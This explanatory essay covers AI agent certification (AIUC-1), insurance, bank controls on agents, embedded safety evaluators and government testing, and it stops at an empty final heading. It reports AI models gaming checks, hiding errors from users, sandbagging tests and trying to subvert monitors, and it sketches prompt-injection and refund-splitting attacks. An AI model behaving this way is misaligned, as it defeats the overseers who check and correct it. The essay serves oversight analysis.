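| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each major change |
| Society | 2 | Prevent help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

These requirements include about 180 more specific controls. Roughly two-thirds are things a company "should" do, and the rest are things it "may" do. One control calls for a notice at the start of a voice call that the speaker is an AI. It would have exposed a failure at Andon Market, where the shop's agent, Luna, told some job applicants only towards the end of the call.

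Several entire requirements are optional, including human review of high-risk outputs, continued monitoring of the risks the company has identified, and a way for users to pause or stop the agent. A buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell whether the agent has any of these. For catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, the main control is to obtain test results from the developer of the underlying model, so the certificate is no more reliable on this risk than the developer's own testing.

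### Four stages and a retest

Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells customer service agents, puts the whole process at roughly four to ten weeks. It has four stages:

1. **Scoping.** The company decides which product to certify and identifies the first gaps. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company has a lot of discretion here.
2. **Evidence collection.** An auditor gathers policies, legal documents and technical records, and the company fills the gaps. According to Sensiba, one of the audit firms, the auditor has to review the code, settings and logs of the working product.
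3. **Technical evaluation.** AIUC runs thousands of simulated attacks and awkward situations, modelled on real failures, and the company repairs the weaknesses they reveal.
4. **Final audit.** The auditor compares all the evidence with the standard and writes a report. AIUC reviews it and issues the certificate.

The certificate lasts 12 months, but it stays valid only if AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months. AI programs run and analyse the tests, and people make the final check, TecnoAndroid reports.

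Schellman, a firm that audits information security, became the first approved auditor in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026). Sensiba and the British standards body BSI also offer audits.

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard | AIUC |
| Approving the auditors | AIUC |
| Choosing the auditor | The company that wants the certificate |
| Auditing the evidence | Schellman, Sensiba, BSI or another approved firm |
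| Running the tests | AIUC |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
| Selling the insurance | AIUC, with cover from other insurers |

Six of the requirements call for third-party testing, and for most of these the company must document the tester's independence. In practice the tester is AIUC, which also wrote the requirements.

### Checking an agent that issues refunds

AIUC's filing outlines how the standard would apply to an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. We can fill in the details with a hypothetical shop whose agent can look up orders and issue refunds of up to $100 each and $2,000 a day in total. Anything larger needs a manager's approval.

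| Subject | What the auditor examines | What the tester tries |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Settings that limit the agent to two tools and to the orders of the customer it is talking to | Claiming a refund on a stranger's order, or asking for the money on a different card |
| Limits | Proof that the payment system enforces both caps | Splitting a $900 refund into nine smaller ones |
| Approval | How the manager approves a refund, and who else could | Posing as the manager in the chat |
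| Logs | Records of every request, payment and approval, which the agent can't alter | Obtaining a refund by trickery, then checking whether the log shows what happened |
| Outside text | Filters for instructions hidden in messages and files | Hiding an order to pay in full inside an uploaded receipt |

The hidden order is an example of prompt injection, in which an agent reads text as information but obeys it as an instruction. Posing as the manager resembles the impersonation behind the MacBook incident at Andon Labs.

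The nine small refunds are the most instructive attack. Each is within the $100 cap and their total is well under the $2,000 cap, so an auditor who confirmed that both caps worked would have found nothing wrong. The shop also needs a limit on how much the agent can refund for one order. Auditors mostly check existing rules, but a tester who behaves like a thief can discover that a rule is missing.

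The logs have to record what the agent did, because its own explanation may be wrong. AIUC warns that the reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it took, and recommends treating such explanations as unverified. AIUC prefers records of which tools the agent used, what it sent them and what they returned.

*Third-party testing of tool calls*, myctrl.tools' copy of an earlier release, lists the test of the agent's tools as mandatory. The manager's approval is a supplementary control, so a refund agent could be certified without it. The final report sets out the findings, repairs and remaining risks, and the shop decides whether to go ahead.

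If the shop rents its agent, the supplier's certificate leaves much of this unsettled. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that such a certificate does not show that a customer has set up the system properly. The voice company ElevenLabs holds a certificate, and businesses have deployed more than three million agents on its platform. These may range from agents that only read out opening hours to agents that can move money.

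### What 5,000 clean tests prove

ElevenLabs' agents went through more than 5,000 simulations, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). If an agent completed 5,000 tests without a failure, the 3/n rule used above for driverless trucks would give 95 per cent confidence that it fails no more than about six times in 10,000. The simulations cover all six categories, so they would give weaker evidence about refunds alone.

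The rule depends on future cases resembling the tests. That is reasonable for honest customers who are confused or in a hurry, but a thief chooses messages because they might work. Suppose one phrasing in 100,000 gets past the agent. A set of 5,000 random tests has about a 95 per cent chance of missing it. A thief whose program sends 100,000 random variations has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and a thief who learns from each refusal may need far fewer. The thief can then keep sending that message, and the agent may fail nearly every time until somebody notices.

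Because the payment system enforces the daily cap, the shop in the example can lose at most $2,000 a day to such a thief. For an agent that handles money, evidence that the caps work therefore matters more than many passed tests. The quarterly retest helps with newly discovered tricks, although a thief may have up to three months to use one before AIUC tests for it. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results as well as the certificate.

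### Who disciplines the certifier?

Zack Korman, a critic whom Zeltser cites, argues that AIUC's combined roles create conflicts of interest at every step. A company that earns money from certificates has a reason to issue them. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings were too generous. According to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), AIUC also helps applicants close gaps before it tests them. This probably makes the agents safer, but it means AIUC partly judges the results of its own advice.

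AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if they certify a dangerous agent and it causes a loss. This differs from credit-rating agencies, which did not insure the bonds they rated.

AIUC's financial incentive to certify strictly depends on how much of each loss it bears. The company announced its first policy, for ElevenLabs, in February 2026 and attributed the cover to unnamed "leading insurers". If those insurers pay most of the claims, AIUC would lose some business and reputation over a bad certificate, but relatively little money. The insurers would then have the stronger reason to be strict, provided they could see the full test results. AIUC would bear no insurance loss for an agent that had a certificate but no policy. It could strengthen its argument by publishing its share of the risk and the number of certified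 agents it insures.

Insurers also need to know how often agents fail and what the failures cost. They have decades of claims for cars. AIUC says its simulations produce the risk profile they need for agents, and an interview with Dattani on the podcast GRC Engineer includes a segment titled "Lloyd's of London & Synthetic Loss Data". Simulated losses are a sensible starting point for a new risk, but finding out whether certified agents cause fewer losses than uncertified ones would take actual claims data from both groups. Without that data, an insurer might halve a premium for a control that does little to reduce losses.

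Even accurate premiums would not reflect every harm. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $1 million or $100 million. It also has little reason to care about harm to people who are unlikely to file a claim. The Stockholm police, for example, were very unlikely to sue the café over its agent's useless sketch. Insurance therefore works best for moderate losses to paying customers, such as refunds.

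AIUC has made inconsistent public statements about what a certificate means. In May 2026, when the audit software company Fieldguide (2026) announced that its agents had passed, Dattani said that auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". Two months later, AIUC correctly told the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety.

Fieldguide's platform also supports AIUC-1 audits, so certified AI agents may help to certify others. In its filing, AIUC acknowledged the danger of shared blind spots and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence".

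Zeltser objected that AIUC-1 rested on AIUC's own authority, since AIUC approves its own auditors. In October 2026 AIUC announced a joint certification with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, according to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The AICPA governs SOC 2, a widely used report on how service companies protect their customers' data. The partnership would largely meet Zeltser's objection if the AICPA took over approving the auditors.

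### What banks demand of their own agents

Large American banks, which have their own money at risk, were blocking outside AI agents from making transactions in customers' accounts by October 2026. The broker Charles Schwab leaned towards letting such agents read balances but not move money, according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*.

In November, Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* reported that several banks were also tightening controls on agents they had built themselves. No bank had suffered a similar incident, but several had set up teams to study how OpenAI's models had escaped and whether the same weaknesses existed in their own systems. The report relies on anonymous sources and does not say how many banks had taken each step. The measures included the following:

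- Banks give each agent defined credentials and permissions, and limit how long it can keep working.
- They keep passwords, activity records and security controls out of the agent's reach, so that it can't alter the evidence of what it did.
- They separate test environments from the systems that run the bank.
- They record which systems an agent used, what it did and whether a person approved.

The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* reports that banks were studying how to detect an agent that uses a human employee's credentials. They were also reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it has started. Banks were testing backup procedures for loan processing and fraud detection because a shutdown could halt either.

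Most of these measures have a counterpart in AIUC-1, but the banks go further on shutdown. AIUC-1 lists the ability to freeze a system as an example of what a company's failure plans might contain. Its published controls do not call for companies to test the freeze or plan how to continue the agent's work afterwards. AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board was stricter than its standard, recommending that institutions test whether staff can stop an agent.

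The banks' conduct supports the view that companies with money at stake will check agents carefully without waiting for a new law. But it is not a pure test of market pressure, because regulators supervise banks closely and these banks tightened their controls only after another company's agents had done damage. They also have security teams that a small shop could never afford. A certificate may be the only outside check available to the shop, and its owner can add the most valuable protection cheaply by asking the bank to cap what the agent can spend.

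## The case for specialist auditors with inside access

For the worst risks, such as help with biological weapons, AIUC's certificate relies mainly on test results from the company that developed the underlying model. Someone still has to check that company, and supporters of specialist auditing believe only experts with access to its unreleased systems, internal records and staff can do so.

Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published the fullest account of this view in January 2026. Brundage, once OpenAI's policy chief, had founded the AI Verification and Research Institute (AVERI) to develop standards for such audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Several of his co-authors worked for AIUC or for the frontier-model assessors METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They did not write on their employers' behalf, but their employers stand to gain work and influence if companies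 accept the argument.

### What an outsider cannot see

Most outside testers use a model as a paying customer would. This lets them discover that it gives dangerous answers, but not that the company has a stronger model running internally or left an embarrassing test out of its report.

Brundage and colleagues expect this gap to widen. Companies may keep their most dangerous models for internal use, and they withhold some details of their safeguards because attackers could exploit them. Outsiders can also learn little about a system of many interacting models from its final answer, and a capable model may deliberately do badly on a test. Publishing everything would help thieves and attackers, so they propose that a trusted outsider read the confidential material and publish a conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

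The company's own safety staff can read that material too, but they work under launch deadlines and may talk themselves out of their doubts. The paper cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify its own work.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 strengthened the case. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have often tested only the final checkpoint, the version of a model about to go on sale. Such a test could not have caught this attack, which happened during development.

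### Four kinds of risk in one company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories of risk:

- **Intentional misuse**, such as a criminal using a model to plan a cyberattack or a fraud.
- **Unintended behaviour**, such as an agent that permanently deletes important files.
- **Information security**, including the theft of customer data or of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
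- **Emergent social phenomena**, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

They compared the list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that did little harm and those that involved other kinds of AI, such as Waymo's cars. It leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to machines. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI omit the fourth category, so an auditor who checked only for compliance with those laws would not ask about self-harm.

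The paper's case for auditing the whole company is that an accurate finding about one system can mislead in four ways. A company may submit its safest product while internally running a research model with fewer safeguards and more tools. It may change a filter or add a tool after the test. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat carries it out in pieces as an agent. Finally, someone who steals the weights from a poorly secured server can run the model without the public product's safeguards.

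Auditors have to examine computing hardware and management as well as models. Records of who approved a release, and under what pressure, help an auditor judge how much to trust the company's other documents.

METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do on their own, has tried something close to a specialist audit with inside access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the danger from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning.

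### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor might write "we found no serious problem" after three weeks with one model or after three years inside the company. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to show readers how much confidence to place in such a finding.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
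|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, plus some internal documents, usually for a few weeks | Most of what the company says about itself | This system showed no glaring problem | Feasible, with early examples |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several systems in more depth, training logs, decision records, past incidents and staff from several departments, for months | That the areas sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | The company's tests hold up, and it followed its rules in the cases examined | Expected by mid-2026 |
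| AAL-3, high | The internals of every model, training data, computing records and internal messages about safety, over several years | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | There has been no large undisclosed training run | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | All of that, plus tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits by several teams | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat | The company is keeping to its commitments, even if it has tried to cheat | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

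Suppose a company claims that none of its models can break into a well-defended network unaided. At AAL-1, the auditor attempts break-ins with the model the company supplies. If the attempts fail, the auditor can report that result for that model but has to take the company's word that it has no stronger one.

The paper describes a review that METR published in October 2025 as one of the first AAL-1 audits. METR checked the argument in Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. Much of the evidence was already in the public version of the report.

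At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's tests and confirms that the model under test is the one customers get. But the auditor still works from samples. If a company made 200 safety decisions in a year and broke its own rules in ten of them, an auditor who picked 20 decisions at random would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten. If the company chose the 20 itself, it could make that almost certain.

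AAL-3 deals with hidden models partly through compute accounting, or tracking what every chip was doing. If a company has 100,000 chips but its records account for only 97,000 of them over 90 days, the other 3,000 could have done about 6.5 million chip-hours of work. If the company's last big model took five million chip-hours to train, the auditor can't rule out that the company secretly trained a successor.

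Those records could be forged, so an AAL-4 auditor takes hardware samples apart to look for tampering and offers rewards to employees who report unexplained computing. The paper compares this level to arms treaty verification and suggests that the United States and China might need it to check each other's companies.

The authors recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading ones. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, and possibly several million dollars a year for the upper levels. Even the highest is small for a company with billions in revenue. A shortage of experts and companies' fear of leaks are more serious obstacles.

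The two lower levels can catch mistakes made by an honest but careless company, and are unlikely to catch deliberate fraud.

### Findings that expire

The paper proposes that each finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safety filter settings and how customers access it. When one of these changes materially, the finding lapses or drops to a lower status until someone reviews it.

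Different parts of a company change at different speeds, so an auditor might examine its management and safety culture once or twice a year, but review each new training run, release or serious incident as it happens. Software would have to monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as the behaviour of the public product, and alert the auditor when something moved outside the approved range.

It is hard to decide which changes to an AI deployment should invalidate an audit finding. Financial auditors have thresholds for which changes matter, but there is no agreed threshold for AI. If adjusting any filter invalidated a finding, a company that updates its products constantly would lose every finding within a week. But if findings lapsed only when the company introduced a new model, it could give an old model access to bank accounts and keep its clean report. The auditor also needs to learn of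 each change, which is a strong argument for having someone permanently inside the company.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. On 15 October the company announced that six METR employees had moved in, according to the French technology site Clubic. They have a desk, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend.

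The team is not allowed to see customer data or privileged exchanges with lawyers, and it usually can't see the models' architecture either. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with its rivals could leak the architecture, though it says it will try to share details when a safety question requires them. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees.

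Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. In the lowest tier, an evaluator investigates a specific question with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give. SecureBio is in this tier now, reviewing the coverage of chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Newer partners start with less access while Anthropic finds out whether they can keep secrets and do the work.

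Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that banks get whole teams of examiners who rotate and follow decades-old procedures, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argues that the six would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and would inevitably leave things unread. He is right that six people can't cover all four of Brundage's risk categories, but they could still investigate a few important claims thoroughly, provided they choose the claims themselves and tell readers what they skipped.

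### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November and said the programme also served its commitments under the White House accord on superintelligence. The company divided the work among four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Two concern reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries many approaches and a grader rewards the successful ones.

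| Assessor | Task | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them | Six people for four months, on agreed claims and models |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour during reinforcement learning, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed | OpenAI's largest training run of this kind; a second assessment, of its monitoring, awaits agreement |
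| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training, to help find and fix faults | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will work on site to judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted). A clean result from a test that misses these behaviors is very weak evidence that a model doesn't have them.

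OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents like the one involving Hugging Face.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows this to whether models ever try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo says a developer needs to be able to make four claims with confidence before continuing. Each claim suggests what kind of evidence would refute it.

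The first claim is that training did not reward subversion. Suppose a model is asked to repair a program and switches off the check that would have exposed its faulty repair. If the grader gives it full marks, training makes the model more likely to do the same again. Records of such rewards would refute the claim. Apollo should be able to look for them, since OpenAI has agreed to supply the results of training runs, with the available reasoning and rewards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. They are worth looking for because the two organisations' earlier joint research found that, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what the grader seemed to reward over what the user had asked for.

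Apollo's second claim is that strong tests and red-teaming find no tendency in the model to subvert its overseers. One reproducible test in which the model disables its monitor would refute this, as would evidence that the tests are weak. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so a test they always recognise is a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere. To check the tests, assessors could also deliberately train a small model to subvert its overseers and see whether the tests detect it.

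The third claim is that no model attempted subversion while the company was using it internally. Finding one genuine attempt in the logs would refute this, but checking a sample of them cannot prove it. If Apollo read 10,000 randomly chosen records and found no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000 under the 3/n rule, which would mean up to 300 attempts across a million tasks.

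The last claim is that monitors would detect subversive reasoning. Assessors can test this by planting examples of such reasoning among ordinary records and counting how many the monitors miss. The claim also fails if a model can subvert its controls without leaving any sign in its written reasoning. This claim matters most because the third claim relies on clean logs, which are reassuring only if an attempt at subversion would have shown up in them.

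Apollo's question has already come up in practice. UA.News reports that during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking from users. If graders rewarded those notes, the notes would count against the first claim. The notes did not occur in internal use, so they do not affect the third claim.

### Was this "employee-like access"?

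On the day Amodei made his pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The November programme gives them technical material, including unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring systems, but access to staff is much more restricted. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names, and none of the four organisations can read staff Slack messages.

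In an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. She values these conversations because employees "help you find your blind spots". Assessors can use training records to answer only the questions they think to ask, whereas an engineer might mention over lunch an experiment that everyone was worried about. If the company chooses which employees assessors can interview, a lack of complaints in those interviews is weak evidence that employees have no concerns.

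The sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left, and that no colleague could explain why this was necessary after Altman's promise. All three may resent their dismissal, but the published terms support their main point, because auditors need permission to talk to staff and an employee would not.

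OpenAI described the programme as a first phase and pointed out that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It did not claim that the programme matched what Altman had said. Companies also fear that evaluators will take secrets to their rivals. That fear justifies guarding a model's design, as Anthropic does, but is a weaker reason to control which engineers may discuss a safety incident.

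Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought the four organisations well chosen, but he pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This may be the programme's largest gap. In Brundage's terms, it means the programme covers models but not management.

### Where the programmes fall on the scale

No official body has graded these programmes, so the placements below are judgements based on their announced terms. A published report could change any of them.

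METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2. It has broad access to records and staff, and can compare what the company writes with what it does. It falls short of AAL-3 because parts of the models are off limits and six people cannot follow every major decision. The paper also requires, at AAL-3, several audit organisations and funding from outside the company.

Apollo's work at OpenAI is harder to assign to a single level. Its access to training records is deep enough for AAL-2 on its four claims, but the restrictions on interviews keep it near AAL-1 for any claims about the company. Its lack of access to Slack matters less here than the critics suggest, since the paper's framework calls for auditors to read internal messages only at AAL-3 and above. OpenAI could therefore break Altman's promise and still host a respectable AAL-2 audit if it let assessors interview anyone they chose.

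METR's assessment at OpenAI covers one training run and Transluce's covers one set of tests, so both are at AAL-1, although they may go deeper than that level requires. Goodfire's work resembles skilled consulting. It may well make the models safer, but it does not belong on the scale because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers, not to give outsiders a verdict.

### The first findings

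The autumn programmes had published little by the end of November. As of 23 November, METR's *Updates* listed no report from the team inside Anthropic. It did list two new reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, but METR labelled them external. Apollo has not said when its four months begin, so its results are unlikely before 2027.

In a pilot at OpenAI that summer, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research found several ways to evade the company's monitoring of its agents, Soni and Mehraj reported in October in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

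Specialists can also find faults in an argument without working inside the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report about the danger of AI automating AI research, and concluded that it did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse questions, and noted that its earlier research had found that answers to similar surveys were poorly calibrated. A reader without METR's experience might have accepted the survey as evidence.

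In each case the company decides what to do next. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the effort may achieve little if findings have little influence on development decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could delay a launch if an assessor told it about a dangerous flaw, but the published terms don't require anyone to pass the finding on to the committee.

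### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors also lack detailed, generally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI. They propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its standards would need the government's final approval.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would do part of this job. The idea dates from July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body to test frontier models before release. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* compares his proposal to FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers under government oversight. The AI companies would pay for the new body, the US government would back it, and independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. Companies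 would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but would later have to pass its tests to sell in the United States.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with other companies on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies now planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a draft executive order that would have involved the government had stalled because it lacked support within the administration.

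*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary by 李, gives the most detail on the plan. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary safety promises, and accredit auditors. Its planners disagree about whether it should also run its own tests, since a US government centre already runs some. They do not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round. Some people in the industry fear that the authority could become a barrier to smaller rivals.

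Common rules could help embedded evaluators considerably. OpenAI defended its restrictions by pointing out that no standard exists, and an authority that required companies to let evaluators choose whom they interview would remove that defence. But the companies that the auditors examine would found the authority, and nobody has announced what it could do to a member that broke the rules. FINRA can discipline brokers because the government backs it. Without that backing, the authority would depend on its members' willingness to obey, and any of the three could leave when a rule became burdensome.

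## The case for government testing and compulsory audits

Supporters of compulsory checks argue that most other arrangements, including the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, depend on companies choosing to take part. A company can ignore its advisers, look for a more lenient auditor or give a tester only a few days, and a careless company is more likely to do so than a careful one. A law applies to careful and careless companies alike. It also comes from a legislature that the people at risk can vote out, which partly provides the democratic approval that van de Poel wanted for technological experiments.

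Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "can almost dictate terms" to outside evaluators. For example, when SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra model, it narrowed its assessment, agreed to five business days and got four, although under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Kokotajlo wants the law to require evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be.

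Opponents doubt that officials would do any better. A column in Semafor argues that the private sector knows far more about AI safety than the government does, and that nobody can yet certify a model as safe. It compares today's models to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of research and regulation to become safe. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* warns that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete.

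The comparison with aeroplanes also supports government testing and compulsory audits. The United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft in 1926, when engineers still had much to learn about why aeroplanes crashed.

### What official testers do

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, offers some of the best evidence that officials can acquire the necessary skill. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute began trying in May 2025 to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse in two products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave its testers far more than a customer gets:

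- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
- versions of the models with some of their guardrails removed
- the company's internal guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger
- the option of having some defences switched off, so that they could test the others separately

The institute attacked the prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. The institute wrote more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, policy enforcement and filter training. By the end, developing a method that got past all the safeguards took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before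 finding such a method.

The testing was closer to a joint effort to fix problems than to a pass-or-fail exam. OpenAI didn't choose or pay the institute's staff, which makes them more independent than most auditors. But the arrangement was voluntary, OpenAI controlled what the staff could see, and they had no power to stop either launch.

The American counterpart, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. In July 2025 it looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, first with early access and then by attacking the released product. It found two that could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers at first thought the flaws were harmless because other protections kept them from being exploited. They then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the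 agent itself, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The centre's mixed team was an advantage, because conventional security specialists might have dismissed those flaws and AI specialists might never have found them. However, the centre seems to have found them only after customers had begun using the product.

### A small centre without a permanent director

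The centre has since weakened. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That would buy at most ten moderate-assurance (AAL-2) audits by Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates, if the centre spent it all on them. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

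The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could soften findings to please the industry, while others hope that closer ties to the president will bring the centre more money. If the reports stay unpublished, outsiders will struggle to tell whether either has happened.

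The centre still develops tests. In October its partner Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or dangerous purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous. A government can keep such questions secret so that developers don't train their models on them. But Scale is hardly disinterested, since Meta bought 49 per cent of it in 2025.

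Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. A chemistry test is of little use for judging an agent that runs a shop. Older methods check whether an agent got the right result, such as booking the correct flight, and can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

### Voluntary access for up to 30 days

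On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models before release. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers can choose to give the government access for "up to 30 days" before they release a model to other trusted partners. An earlier version proposed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could offer two days and still comply. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so a company would have to grant nearly the whole period to meet the evaluators' guideline of 20 working days.

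The order covers only a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The process does not check whether an agent pays its suppliers or a robot stops for a child. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

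Agencies had 60 days to design the framework for carrying out the order. In August the White House said it had no plans to publish the framework (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). In September a coalition of AI policy advocates asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner asked, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, the British institute could lose early access to American models.

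The Semafor column partly defends the secrecy. It suggests that the main benefit of early access is a head start for the government on new capabilities, including offensive ones, which any government would want to keep private. That is a good reason to classify the test questions, but not to hide the rules. The head start also casts doubt on the government's independence, because the agency that decides which models need review may want to use those capabilities itself.

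### How the government held back two models

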